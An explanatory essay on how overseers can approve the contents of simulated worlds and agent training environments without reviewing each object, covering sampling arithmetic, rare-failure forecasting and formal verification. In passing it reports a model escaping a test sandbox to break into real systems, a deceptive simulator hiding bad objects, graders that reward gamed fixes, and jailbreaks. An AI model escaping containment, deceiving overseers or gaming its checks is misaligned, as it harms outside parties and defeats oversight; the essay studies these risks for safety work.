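# How to approve or reject the contents of a simulated world when humans cannot review every object

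## What does it mean to approve or reject the contents of a simulated world?

A simulated world is a setting that a computer program creates and runs, with places, things and often characters. Examples include the setting of a chatbot's story and an imitation office or laboratory where a company trains an AI system. Approving or rejecting something in such a world means deciding whether to let it in. People can decide item by item when the world is small. But programs now produce worlds much faster than anyone can look through them, so most of these decisions have to be made without a person reviewing each item.

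A *simulator* is any system that produces simulated worlds. An *agent* is a program that takes actions to pursue a task. An *object* is one item to be approved or rejected, which can be as small as a door or as large as a whole environment and the agents in it. A *simulacrum* (plural *simulacra*) is a character or process that a simulator simulates, as distinct from the simulator itself. The *overseers* are the people who judge whether objects are acceptable, and their *approval budget* is the number of objects they can judge in the time available. A *criterion* is a rule or procedure that accepts or rejects an object without a new human judgement.

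### Two kinds of simulator

One kind of simulator uses a language model to play out scenes. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how it works. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. A sampling program draws one of them, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the text opens with a detective questioning a suspect, the loop continues the interrogation, and the suspect may lie or plead although nobody wrote the part. The simulator is the model together with the sampling loop and the user interface, and the simulacra, such as the detective and the suspect, come into being only when it runs.

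Only some simulacra pursue goals. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) contrast a prompt for a tranquil forest, which yields moss and sunlight, with a prompt for a persuasive speech on recycling, which yields a speaker who urges an audience to act. They also point out that a model whose only objective is prediction does not favor its characters' goals. For example, it will write enemies for the hero of a story because stories contain enemies.

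A language model also has no fixed stock of objects that an overseer could inspect beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object does not settle on one before it answers questions about it. If the player asks for the final answer again, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. The same is true of characters, so approving one run of a prompt does not mean approving the next.

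The other kind of simulator is software that builds environments in which AI agents train or take tests. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines such an environment as a dynamic system that simulates a real-world scenario and that a model can interact with. It has a hidden state, a set of permitted actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward that measures how well the agent is doing. Developers use simulations because practice in the real world is costly, can expose private data, can't be repeated exactly, and is sometimes dangerous, as it would be for an untrained program learning to drive on public roads.

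*POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose software turns scientific code into exercises for agents, lists four parts of an object in this setting: a task description, a dataset, a sandbox (a sealed-off computer in which the work takes place) and a script that grades the result. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used software to build and check 807,693 programming environments from more than 52,000 public code collections. Li and colleagues add that some builders write an environment's rules in code, while others let a neural network work out what happens next. In the second case, a model is also simulating the environment, so the two settings overlap.

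### Where the question comes from

Luke Marks raised this question in June 2023 in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems act as people intend. Marks pictured a simulator as a box whose volume corresponds to the most complex simulation it can run. The box holds objects, typically environments with various agents, and each object takes up space in proportion to its complexity.

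Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, later gave this volume a mathematical form:

v = max K(ω), over all simulacra ω that the simulator can produce.

Here K(ω) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ω, the length of the shortest program that generates it on a fixed universal computer. K(ω) limits how intricate any one simulacrum can be, which affects how dangerous it can be, but it doesn't similarly limit how many objects need review, since a very short program can generate a million houses.

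By default, nothing in a simulated world marks its contents as good or bad. In what Marks calls *conditioning*, a person tells the simulator which of its objects are good and which are bad, and training on those judgements makes the good kind more likely. (Elsewhere the word often just means supplying a prompt.) The best-known method of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shanahan and colleagues report that makers of commercial chatbots use it extensively, along with a variant in which another model acts as the critic, because a model without such training is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text. They add that these guardrails can also dampen a model's creativity.

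Conditioning can go wrong without anyone noticing. In Marks's picture, a good box would come to contain only good objects, while a deceitful one would hide bad objects under good ones. A person who sees only the top layer would approve of both boxes. Marks then says that a box meant to hold many objects "needs a more scalable criterion", because the person who first instructed it can approve objects only at a limited rate.

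This is one sentence in a forum post mostly about the mathematics of agents, and it raises the question more than it answers it. Marks suggested that a safety criterion might be expressed in logic but did not supply one, and conceded that even a successful criterion would not make such models safe in every respect. The 2024 paper argues that a simulator cannot prove its simulacra acceptable by inspecting their design, and proposes judging full simulations from partial ones instead.

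### A town of 1,000,000 objects

Suppose a simulator generates a town of 1,000,000 objects. These include houses, shops, road signs, letters in letterboxes, and residents with jobs and quarrels. They also include self-contained exercises for AI agents, such as running the post office for a day. The overseers have time to judge 3,000 objects, or 0.3 per cent of the town, so they need a criterion for approving or rejecting the other 997,000.

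The town is invented, but its proportions are close to current practice. Chen and colleagues built a collection four fifths the town's size. Zhang and colleagues' software accepted 97,659 environments by automatic checks, and human reviewers then examined a random 600 of them, or 0.6 per cent.

### Four reasons to reject an object

An object may be broken. A door in the town opens onto nothing, or the post office exercise refers to a ledger that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues use typical checks for this kind of fault. The data files must exist, the model solution must run in the sandbox and reproduce the reference answer exactly, and the grading script must accept that answer and reject representative wrong ones. The software in *Tev* (2026) admits an environment only if it passes eight automatic gates, each matched to a named type of failure. Crude checks can miss faults. According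 to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a check that looks only at a program's exit code, the number that signals success or failure, can accept an environment in which the intended tests never ran. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) finds no standard for a correct environment that transfers between fields, because a test for databases is of little use in testing something else.

Other objects work but teach or test the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe a grading script that was meant to confirm that an agent had repaired a fault in a program. The script never ran the program. It searched the code for certain expressions, which a faulty repair could also contain, so an agent trained on many such tasks would be rewarded for writing those expressions whether or not its repairs worked. The fault can also lie in the collection as a whole. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026)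 observes that checks on single environments mainly establish that each one is valid. These checks leave open whether the pool makes a good training set. Ten thousand sound but nearly identical bakeries would each pass, but an agent trained on them would learn little about anything else. This kind of quality is harder to define than soundness, and Li and colleagues judge that methods for checking correctness are well established, while diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world remain under-researched.

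A third ground for rejection is that an agent in the object could do harm outside the simulation. Shanahan and colleagues note that role-play can have real effects, through the person who reads it or through tools such as email, and that the difference between playing an agent and being one then starts to look unimportant. Marks goes further and holds that simulating an optimizer, a system that steers events towards outcomes it prefers, amounts to creating one. Harm of this general kind has happened. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which a model reached the internet during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found them in a review of 141,006 test runs. The agent in those cases was the model under test, not a character invented by a simulator. A criterion should have rejected the combination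 of a capable agent and an environment it could get out of.

Lastly, running an object might wrong a being inside it. If a resident of the town can suffer, then a scene in which other residents torment her contains real suffering, whatever the scene's purpose. Whether any simulacrum can suffer is disputed. Bereska and Gavves recall a chatbot that convinced its operator it was sentient and asked for help to get out, and they call the justification for such moral concern debatable. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a simulacrum appears to have beliefs and goals only to the extent that it plays a character who has them. If so, a convincing display of pain is poor evidence of pain. Simulacra might still be able to suffer, however, and overseers who give that possibility some weight have a reason to reject objects that might contain suffering.

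### When the verdict has to come

Reviewers can wait until after a trial run to decide whether an object is broken or misleading, and the run is often the best way to find out. Chen and colleagues run every grading script on both the faulty and the repaired version of a program, and keep the script only if it fails the faulty version and passes the repaired one. Running a bad script wastes some computing time, while a misleading environment does its damage later, once an agent trains in it or somebody trusts its scores.

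Overseers have no such interval when a simulation harms the outside world or wrongs a being inside it. Suppose the town's post office has a working email connection, and the overseers want to know whether a certain resident would use it to defraud real people. If they run the town and watch, a resident willing to commit fraud will do so, and they will reject the resident only after the first victim has paid. In the 2023 post, Marks argued that simulating a world containing a general intelligence to see whether its aims are acceptable is the same process as simulating it for any other purpose, and carries the same risks. The point is even clearer for a being that can suffer, because it suffers in a trial run just as it would in any other.

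A sealed trial run is only a partial safeguard. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, cut off external network access when agents work in their sandboxes. A good seal protects other people's computers, but somebody has to establish beforehand that it will hold, and the overseers who read the output remain a channel to the outside. The seal also makes no difference to a being inside the simulation.

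For these two reasons, a criterion has to rely on what exists before the full run: a prompt, program code, or the record of a smaller and safer run. With a language model, that may be very little, because its simulacra do not exist until it runs and the same prompt can lead to different ones.

### Two kinds of error

A criterion can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* lets in an object that the overseers would reject if they knew everything relevant about it, and a *false rejection* keeps out an object that they would accept with the same knowledge. This fully informed judgement may differ from the one they reach after a quick look.

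Zhang and colleagues' review covered only environments the software had accepted, so it gives an estimate of how many bad ones the software accepted, but not of how many good ones it rejected. Of the 600 environments in the sample, 573 met every requirement. The other 27, or 4.5 per cent, failed at least one or left the reviewers unable to decide. At that rate, about 4,400 of the collection's 97,659 environments would have the same trouble, though the estimate is rough because the reviewers guaranteed each category of task a minimum number of places in the sample.

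A usable criterion must take little effort to apply to each object, because it will be applied to nearly all of them. It must produce a decision in time, which for some objects means before they run. It must rarely accept bad objects, but it must also accept enough objects to be useful. A rule that rejects everything would never let in a bad object, but it would leave the world empty.

These demands conflict. Suppose that 10,000 of the town's million objects are unacceptable, and that a criterion rejects 99 per cent of them but also a tenth of the good ones. The town then opens with 891,000 good objects and 100 bad ones, and 99,000 good objects have been wrongly rejected. If the 100 bad objects are street lamps that do not light, the overseers can probably accept the result. If they are residents who can break into real computers, the criterion has failed, even though it stopped 99 per cent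 of the bad objects.

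## Why can a fixed number of human approvals not cover a growing world?

Instead of using a criterion, the town's overseers could judge 3,000 of its 1,000,000 objects, chosen at random, and admit the whole town if all 3,000 are good. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much they can infer from those 3,000 about the other 997,000.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that a share p of the town's objects is bad. One randomly chosen object is then good with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen objects are all good with probability of very nearly (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean sample is unlikely, so a clean sample is evidence against large values of p. By the usual convention, the overseers rule out every value of p that would have given them less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean sample. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

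(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With n = 3,000, p is about 0.1 per cent, so the overseers can be 95 per cent confident that the town contains no more than about 1,000 bad objects. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a bad object can do.

Now suppose that the town contains exactly one bad object. A random sample of n objects out of N includes it with probability n/N, which is 0.3 per cent for 3,000 reviews. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the overseers would have to review 95 per cent of the town. The same arithmetic gives the cases in between:

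| Bad objects in the town | Chance that 3,000 reviews find at least one | Reviews needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |

Even in the last row, the sample misses most of the bad objects. If 1,000 objects are bad, a sample of 3,000 will contain three of them on average. The overseers would learn that the town has a problem, but they would still have to find the other 997.

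### When a fixed budget is enough

There is a good reply to all this, and opinion pollsters rely on it. A poll of a few thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The standard error of an estimated share, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

The population size, N, appears only in the second factor, which is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the population. If 1 per cent of the town's objects are bad, an estimate from 3,000 random reviews will usually be within about 0.36 percentage points of the true share, even if the town has a billion objects. Likewise, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers would have learned nearly as much about a collection a thousand times larger from the 600 environments they examined.

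So if the overseers can tolerate a small share of bad objects, a fixed budget is still enough however large the town becomes. They can keep sampling 3,000 objects and step in when the estimated share of bad ones is too high.

The reply fails when the harm depends on the number of bad objects rather than their share. A sample of 3,000 with no bad objects still allows a bad share of 0.1 per cent, which is 1,000 objects in a town of a million and 1,000,000 in a town of a billion. To keep the possible number of bad objects within a limit K in a town of N objects, the overseers must bound the bad share at K/N. A clean sample of n objects bounds it at about 3/n, so they need roughly 3N/K reviews, a number that grows in proportion to the town. Holding the limit at 1,000 bad objects takes 3,000 reviews in a town of a million and 3,000,000 in a town of a billion.

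### A real case of partial review

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this choice when they built WorldScope, a collection of questions about simulated tabletops, described in *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds*. The questions train and test models on what they can and can't conclude from a picture. For example, if two bottles are visible on a table and a monitor hides part of it, the right answer to how many bottles are on the table may be "at least two".

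The researchers made 240 scenes for the main collection, each with three, six or nine target objects on a table in a furnished room, and rendered every scene from nine camera positions. A program then worked out what can be established about the scene from each set of pictures and turned the results into questions. It produced 1.2 million questions from 4,281 pictures, or 5,000 for every scene.

People reviewed every scene, checking that it was physically plausible, that its objects were recognisable and that the camera angles were usable. Doing the same for the training questions would have taken 5,000 times as many reviews. They instead checked a random sample of 12,000 questions, or 1 per cent, spread across the kinds of question and scene. For the benchmark, the much smaller set of questions used to score models, they reviewed every candidate and kept 97.2 per cent.

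The account of this review does not include the number of failures among the 12,000 questions. If every one had passed, the 3/n rule would still allow about 300 faulty questions in the full 1.2 million. If the training questions were faulty at the benchmark candidates' rate of 2.8 per cent, there would be about 33,600. The true number could be outside this range because the benchmark came mostly from different scenes.

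The division of labour still makes sense, because one wrong answer among a million training questions does little damage, while one in a 5,000-question test affects every model's score. But approving a scene does not ensure that the 5,000 questions derived from it are correct, since they also depend on the program that writes them. A sample of 12,000 questions would quickly expose a program error that spoils one question in a hundred, but would probably miss an error that spoils one in a million.

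### Samples that are not random, and worlds that change

The arithmetic so far applies only if every object is equally likely to be sampled. Overseers who judge only the houses they happen to pass learn little about the cellars. Likewise, approving any number of items from the top layer of Marks's deceitful box would leave the lower layers unexamined.

Random sampling is especially difficult with a language model because the model creates objects in response to prompts, and testers do not know which prompts future users will write. Testers can sample at random from their own prompts, but the resulting bound applies only to prompts of that kind. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a shift in the inputs can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. The shift may be accidental or come from jailbreaks, which are prompts people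 write to get around a model's safeguards.

Approvals also go out of date. If each object in the town has a 1 per cent chance of changing on any given day, then after 69 days about half of the overseers' verdicts are about objects that have since changed. Overseers can keep their estimate of the share of bad objects current if they have 3,000 reviews a month, but not if they have 3,000 in total, because they will have none left to check later changes.

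### Combinations, containers and nested simulations

Two acceptable objects can be unacceptable together. A letter containing the password to a bank's computer is harmless in a locked archive, and an inquisitive postman is harmless on most of his rounds. The overseers might accept both and still object to the postman carrying the letter.

A town of N objects contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 × 10^11 for a million objects. A person who judged one pair every second without stopping would need about 16,000 years. The 3,000 objects in the sample form only 4.5 million pairs among themselves, so overseers who considered all of them would cover about nine in every million pairs in the town. The town also contains about 1.7 × 10^17 groups of three objects. Doubling the number of objects about quadruples the number of pairs.

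The objects in most of these pairs never meet. A teapot in the north of the town has no effect on a road sign in the south, so the overseers could reasonably ignore that pair. But to do so, they need a rule for deciding which objects can affect each other, and that rule is already part of a criterion.

The count also depends on what the overseers treat as one object. If a house has ten rooms, with ten cupboards in each room and ten items in each cupboard, anyone who approves it from the street also lets in 1,110 rooms, cupboards and items they have not seen. WorldScope shows how quickly contents multiply. Wang and colleagues turned their 240 scenes into 14,400 complete worlds by changing objects hidden from one camera. The worlds come in groups of three that look identical from that camera.

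Some objects can contain further simulations. A resident of the town might own a computer and use it to run a second town. If ten residents do this, and ten residents of each new town do the same, there are 111 towns on three levels. The real computer has to run them all, which limits how many levels there can be and how detailed they are, but that limit doesn't depend on how much people can review. The first town's inventory would show the other 110 towns only as ten ordinary computers. With a language model, nesting takes almost no effort, since a character in a story can tell another story.

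### Forecasting failures that the sample does not contain

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how close an object came to failing. That information matters because many narrow passes in a sample are a warning that objects outside it may fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this kind of information to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

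Since a language model's answers to the same prompt vary, the researchers measure each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, the probability that the model's output shows a specified bad behaviour. A prompt that got a harmless answer in the test may still have a p of one in 100,000. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

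log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to prompts rarer than any they tested.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in a thousand has 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5. On the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by the same factor, five sixths, with every further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 4.2 for ten thousand prompts, 3.5 for a hundred thousand and 2.9 for a million. The worst prompt in a million would then produce the bad behaviour about once in 800 attempts, though the worst prompt in the test did so only about once in 100,000.

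To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to extract instructions for making it. They used small sets of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of set sizes and models, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a second experiment, the researchers forecast how likely the worst of many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) was to make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from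 0 to 1.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a resident who defrauds real people, the chance of getting at least one such resident is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. An overseer who judged the prompts one by one would have little reason to reject any of them.

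The forecast assumes that the highest scores keep following the line beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when these assumptions are false. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in actual use would contain about a hundred. If the scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no method of extrapolation can recover that information. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

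Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores do lie on the line through its test scores. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. It would help overseers who can retrain their simulator, but not those who can only inspect its output.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge related limits. They did not study shifts between the test prompts and the prompts in use, and their largest sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports a reliable forecast for unseen prompts, but it extrapolated only a short way, using 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70 per cent. The set contained 309 requests in 25 wordings each, so a random split would put versions of most requests on both sides.

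Another approach is to search for rare failures directly. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model begin many outputs, then repeatedly shift sampling towards the beginnings that look most likely to end in the failure. This gives better estimates than random sampling for the same effort. But it works by producing more failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately inducing severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Overseers who must decide before a simulation runs therefore cannot use it on the objects that worry them most.

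Forecasting can use a small sample to make predictions about a much larger set of objects, which weakens the case against a fixed number of approvals. But it estimates how bad the worst object is likely to be without identifying that object. It also requires already having an automatic way to recognise bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues used a crude one, searching outputs for a fixed sentence or keyword because no person could have judged hundreds of thousands of them.

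### The cost of agreeing on what is acceptable

Human approvals also show whoever builds a criterion what the overseers want, and they can reveal disagreements among the overseers. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication is needed, at a minimum, to reach agreement about what the overseers want. A later section covers the separate question of how many verdicts a model needs in order to learn from them.

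In Nayebi's model, a group of A agents, including both people and AI systems, has to agree about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of the D possible states of the world. The agents may start with different beliefs about which state is the true one, and they revise these beliefs as they exchange messages. They agree when, with probability greater than 1 − δ, any two agents' expected scores differ by no more than ε on every objective.

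The other assumptions are favourable. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, receive every message intact and do not try to deceive each other. Nayebi proves that even so, there are cases in which any method of reaching agreement must exchange at least on the order of

M × A² × log(1/ε)

bits. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, builds up the formula from its parts. In the worst case each pair of agents needs about log(1/ε) bits to bring their estimates within ε of each other, there are on the order of A² pairs, and the agents have to repeat the exercise for each of the M objectives. Doubling the number of values therefore doubles the cost, and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples it.

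The theorem leaves the constant factor open, so the following figures only indicate scale. Locating a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits. Four overseers and one AI system make ten pairs, so with 50 values the total is about 3,300 bits. The town's 3,000 yes-or-no verdicts can carry at most 3,000 bits. With ten overseers instead of four, the total rises to about 18,000 bits.

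For one broad class of procedures, in which no single message changes anyone's beliefs very much, Nayebi proves a larger bound:

M × A² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. The number of states, D, can be enormous. If the overseers' judgement of an object depends on 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible combinations. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a post that summarises the work, Nayebi calls this the more important barrier in practice. The post adds that for agents with limited computing power, who learn about the world by sampling it, the cost can grow exponentially with D when rare events matter.

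These worst-case results show that agreement requires this much communication for some objectives and beliefs, but those of real overseers may be much easier to reconcile. The A² term comes from requiring every pair to agree. Nayebi's post notes that people often do not care whether AI systems agree with one another as long as each agrees with the people, in which case the number of bits grows only in proportion to A. The bits also need not come from verdicts on objects. A written sentence carries far more information than a yes or a no, and a language model has already learned a lot about human preferences from its training text.

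Agreement is also possible in principle. Nayebi gives a procedure that reaches it in at most on the order of MA²D + M³A⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, and recommends keeping the list of values short and concentrating on the states where errors would be dangerous. The work of reviewing objects grows with the number of objects in the town, but none of these formulas contains that number. Another million houses of a familiar kind would not increase the number of messages needed to agree about houses, but a single new kind of object could add states about which the overseers have not yet agreed.

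## Can the criterion be written as a formal specification?

A *formal specification* states the conditions an acceptable object must meet, in language precise enough for a computer to check them. Overseers who don't have time to review every object in the town can study and approve one specification, and a computer then checks every object against it. The amount of human work depends on the length of the specification, not the size of the town.

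Reviewing a specification instead of each object saves work but adds a new risk. If an overseer misses a gap in the specification, every bad object the gap allows gets in, whereas misjudging a single object lets in only that one.

### Conditions that are easy to write

The method needs a language for describing objects, a condition stated in that language, and a checker. For the layout of the town, the language could contain each object's coordinates and a few basic statements, such as Solid(x), Overlap(x, y) and Supports(y, x). First-order logic combines statements of this sort using "and", "or", "not" and "if", together with the symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). The condition that no two solid objects overlap then becomes

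∀x ∀y: if Solid(x) and Solid(y) and x ≠ y, then not Overlap(x, y).

The checker is a program that tests every pair. The town has too many pairs for a person to judge, but a computer making a billion comparisons a second would finish in about eight minutes.

The next condition, that something holds up every object, looks just as easy:

∀x: OnGround(x), or ∃y: Supports(y, x).

But two crates floating in mid-air satisfy it if the town's records list each as resting on the other. The overseers meant a chain of supports that ends at the ground, and first-order logic can't express a chain of unlimited length using Supports alone. One remedy is to have the simulator assign every object a whole number, zero or higher, and require that any object not on the ground rest on something with a smaller number. The two crates now fail, since they can't each have a smaller number than the other. For any object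 that passes, the numbers decrease from one support to the next, so the chain has to end at the ground.

The checker only compares these numbers and doesn't have to work them out. Computer scientists call this kind of attachment a *certificate*, meaning evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check.

### "No agent here can do harm outside"

The condition that no agent in the town can do harm outside it is much harder to write down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a similar requirement, that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it and their world, so a robust definition needs a detailed model of that world. The developers could settle for a chatbot that never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also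 disagree about borderline cases of harm.

Marks's 2023 post suggests where logic might come in. It borrows its notation from Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent mathematically. The agent chooses an action a, the rest of the world does e, and together they produce an outcome, a·e. If S is a set of outcomes, the agent can prevent S when

∃a ∀e: a·e is not in S.

Let S contain every outcome in which a resident of the town harms someone outside. If the simulator can cut the post office's connection, and cutting it rules out harm whatever the residents do, then the harm is preventable in this sense. Marks also defines a weaker version for uncertain cases, in which the action only has to succeed with a probability above some threshold. A simulator with a good criterion would assess each potential simulacrum and accept it if it was highly certain that any bad influence on the real world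 was either preventable or not a live possibility. Marks thought that if the criterion could be expressed simply in first-order logic, a simulator might be able to apply it symbolically.

The formula is short because most of the detail is in the definitions of its terms. Somebody has to list everything the agent and the rest of the world might do, and decide which outcomes belong in S. Satisfying the formula also means only that a preventive action exists, so a simulator that could cut the connection might still leave it open.

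By Marks's own account, such a criterion would restrict only the influence that simulated agents and nested simulators have beyond their own world, so it would leave broken objects, misleading ones and suffering residents untouched. Even within that scope, what counts as a bad influence would come from the simulator's conditioning, and so from the same limited supply of human approvals. (A simulator that tries to prove such things about agents as capable as itself also runs into Löb's theorem, which the next section explains.)

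### What a checker can decide

Even if the overseers agree on a definition of harm that includes sending a fraudulent email to a real person, no checker can correctly determine, for every resident's program, whether that resident will ever send one. This follows from a theorem the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

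No checker can correctly predict, for every possible resident, whether that resident will ever send a fraudulent email. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program P, we can build a resident who privately runs P and sends a fraudulent email if P stops, but never otherwise. A checker that was always right about the email would therefore always be right about whether P stops.

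Real computers have finite memories, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them. But even a 300-bit memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, which is too many to check in practice. The overseers could also ask a narrower question, such as whether the resident will send the email within its first billion steps. That question always has a computable answer, but no general method of finding it is much quicker than running the program for a billion steps, which the overseers wanted to avoid because the resident might suffer.

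Rice's theorem does not rule out a useful checker, because it concerns only checkers that must always answer yes or no correctly. A checker that may also return "unknown" can be *sound*, meaning that it never passes a program that lacks the required property. For example, it could pass a resident only if the resident's program contains no instruction that uses the network. A machine can check this quickly from the program's text, and a resident who passes cannot send email. The checker would return "unknown" for the fraudster, but also for an honest postman whose program contains a network instruction that never runs. If the overseers reject every unknown, they gain safety but also reject some acceptable residents, a tradeoff that a later section examines.

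Panigrahy and Sharan report a related limit in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. Under their strict definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain; trusted if people assume it is accurate; and human-level if it always matches or exceeds what people can do. A checker that overseers can trust never to be wrong will therefore sometimes have to abstain on questions a person could answer.

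The overseers can also require the simulator to supply a proof with every object. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that finding a program together with a proof of its good behaviour is far harder than checking the proof, which takes only a few hundred lines of code. The checker then only has to check the supplied proof, rather than analyse an arbitrary program, and it rejects any object without a valid one. How many good objects it rejects depends on how good the simulator is at finding proofs.

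### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues develop these ideas into a family of methods called *guaranteed safe AI*. They designed it for AI systems that act in the real world, but it also applies to the contents of simulated worlds. It has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, to the extent that the world model is correct. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

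Each component comes in weaker and stronger forms, which the paper arranges in levels:

| Component | A weak form | An intermediate form | The strongest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | People judge by intuition | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
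| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failure | A proven limit on failure, with a proof that people can read |

On this scale, the town's overseers judging objects one at a time are only one level above having no specification at all.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee by an amount that the overseers can sometimes calculate. Suppose that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and that a verifier has proved that an agent will satisfy the specification for n steps. The agent will then do so in reality with a probability of at least

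(1 − ε)^n.

A proof covering 1,000 steps supports a confidence of only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The proposal therefore favours guarantees that cover a short period and then need renewing.

Simulated worlds have an advantage here. If programmers wrote the town's rules in code, that code is an exact model of everything that happens inside the town, so ε is zero for any condition that concerns only the inside. The advantage disappears when a neural network works out what happens next. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions don't show that a learned model is safe, because errors in its memory or in how it represents cause and effect can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learning a predictive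 model alongside a simpler symbolic version of it, so that a verifier can check the symbolic one. This is more a research programme than a finished method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise lists world models with formal guarantees as a goal but says they are still hard to construct.

David Dalrymple (davidad) argues for this division of labour in *A list of core AI safety problems*. A very capable AI may produce plans too complicated for any team of people to check. But people may still be able to check the specification and the *ontology*, the list of kinds of things the plan can refer to, because scientific principles and requirements are usually much simpler than engineering blueprints. A verified program then checks the plan. Similarly, the town's inventory has a million entries, but the town might have only a few hundred kinds of object,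 and its rules might fit in a book.

davidad adds that this arrangement removes an incentive to deceive. An AI that people train on their approval of its plans learns to produce plans that look good to them. If the AI instead has to satisfy a specification, people can look at simulated consequences merely to notice requirements they forgot, and the AI gains nothing by impressing them. He also advises against trying to specify everything that people value. It is enough at first to specify the absence of catastrophe, along with a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, though he concedes that even the absence of catastrophe will take a great deal of effort to specify.

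One reader of davidad's post doubted that any verifier could handle so many possible states, since it would have to group states together and lose precision. davidad agreed that there is a trade-off between computing time and precision, but replied that the resulting bounds can still be sound. If they are too loose to show that a plan is safe, the plan stays in its box, so the method becomes useless rather than dangerous.

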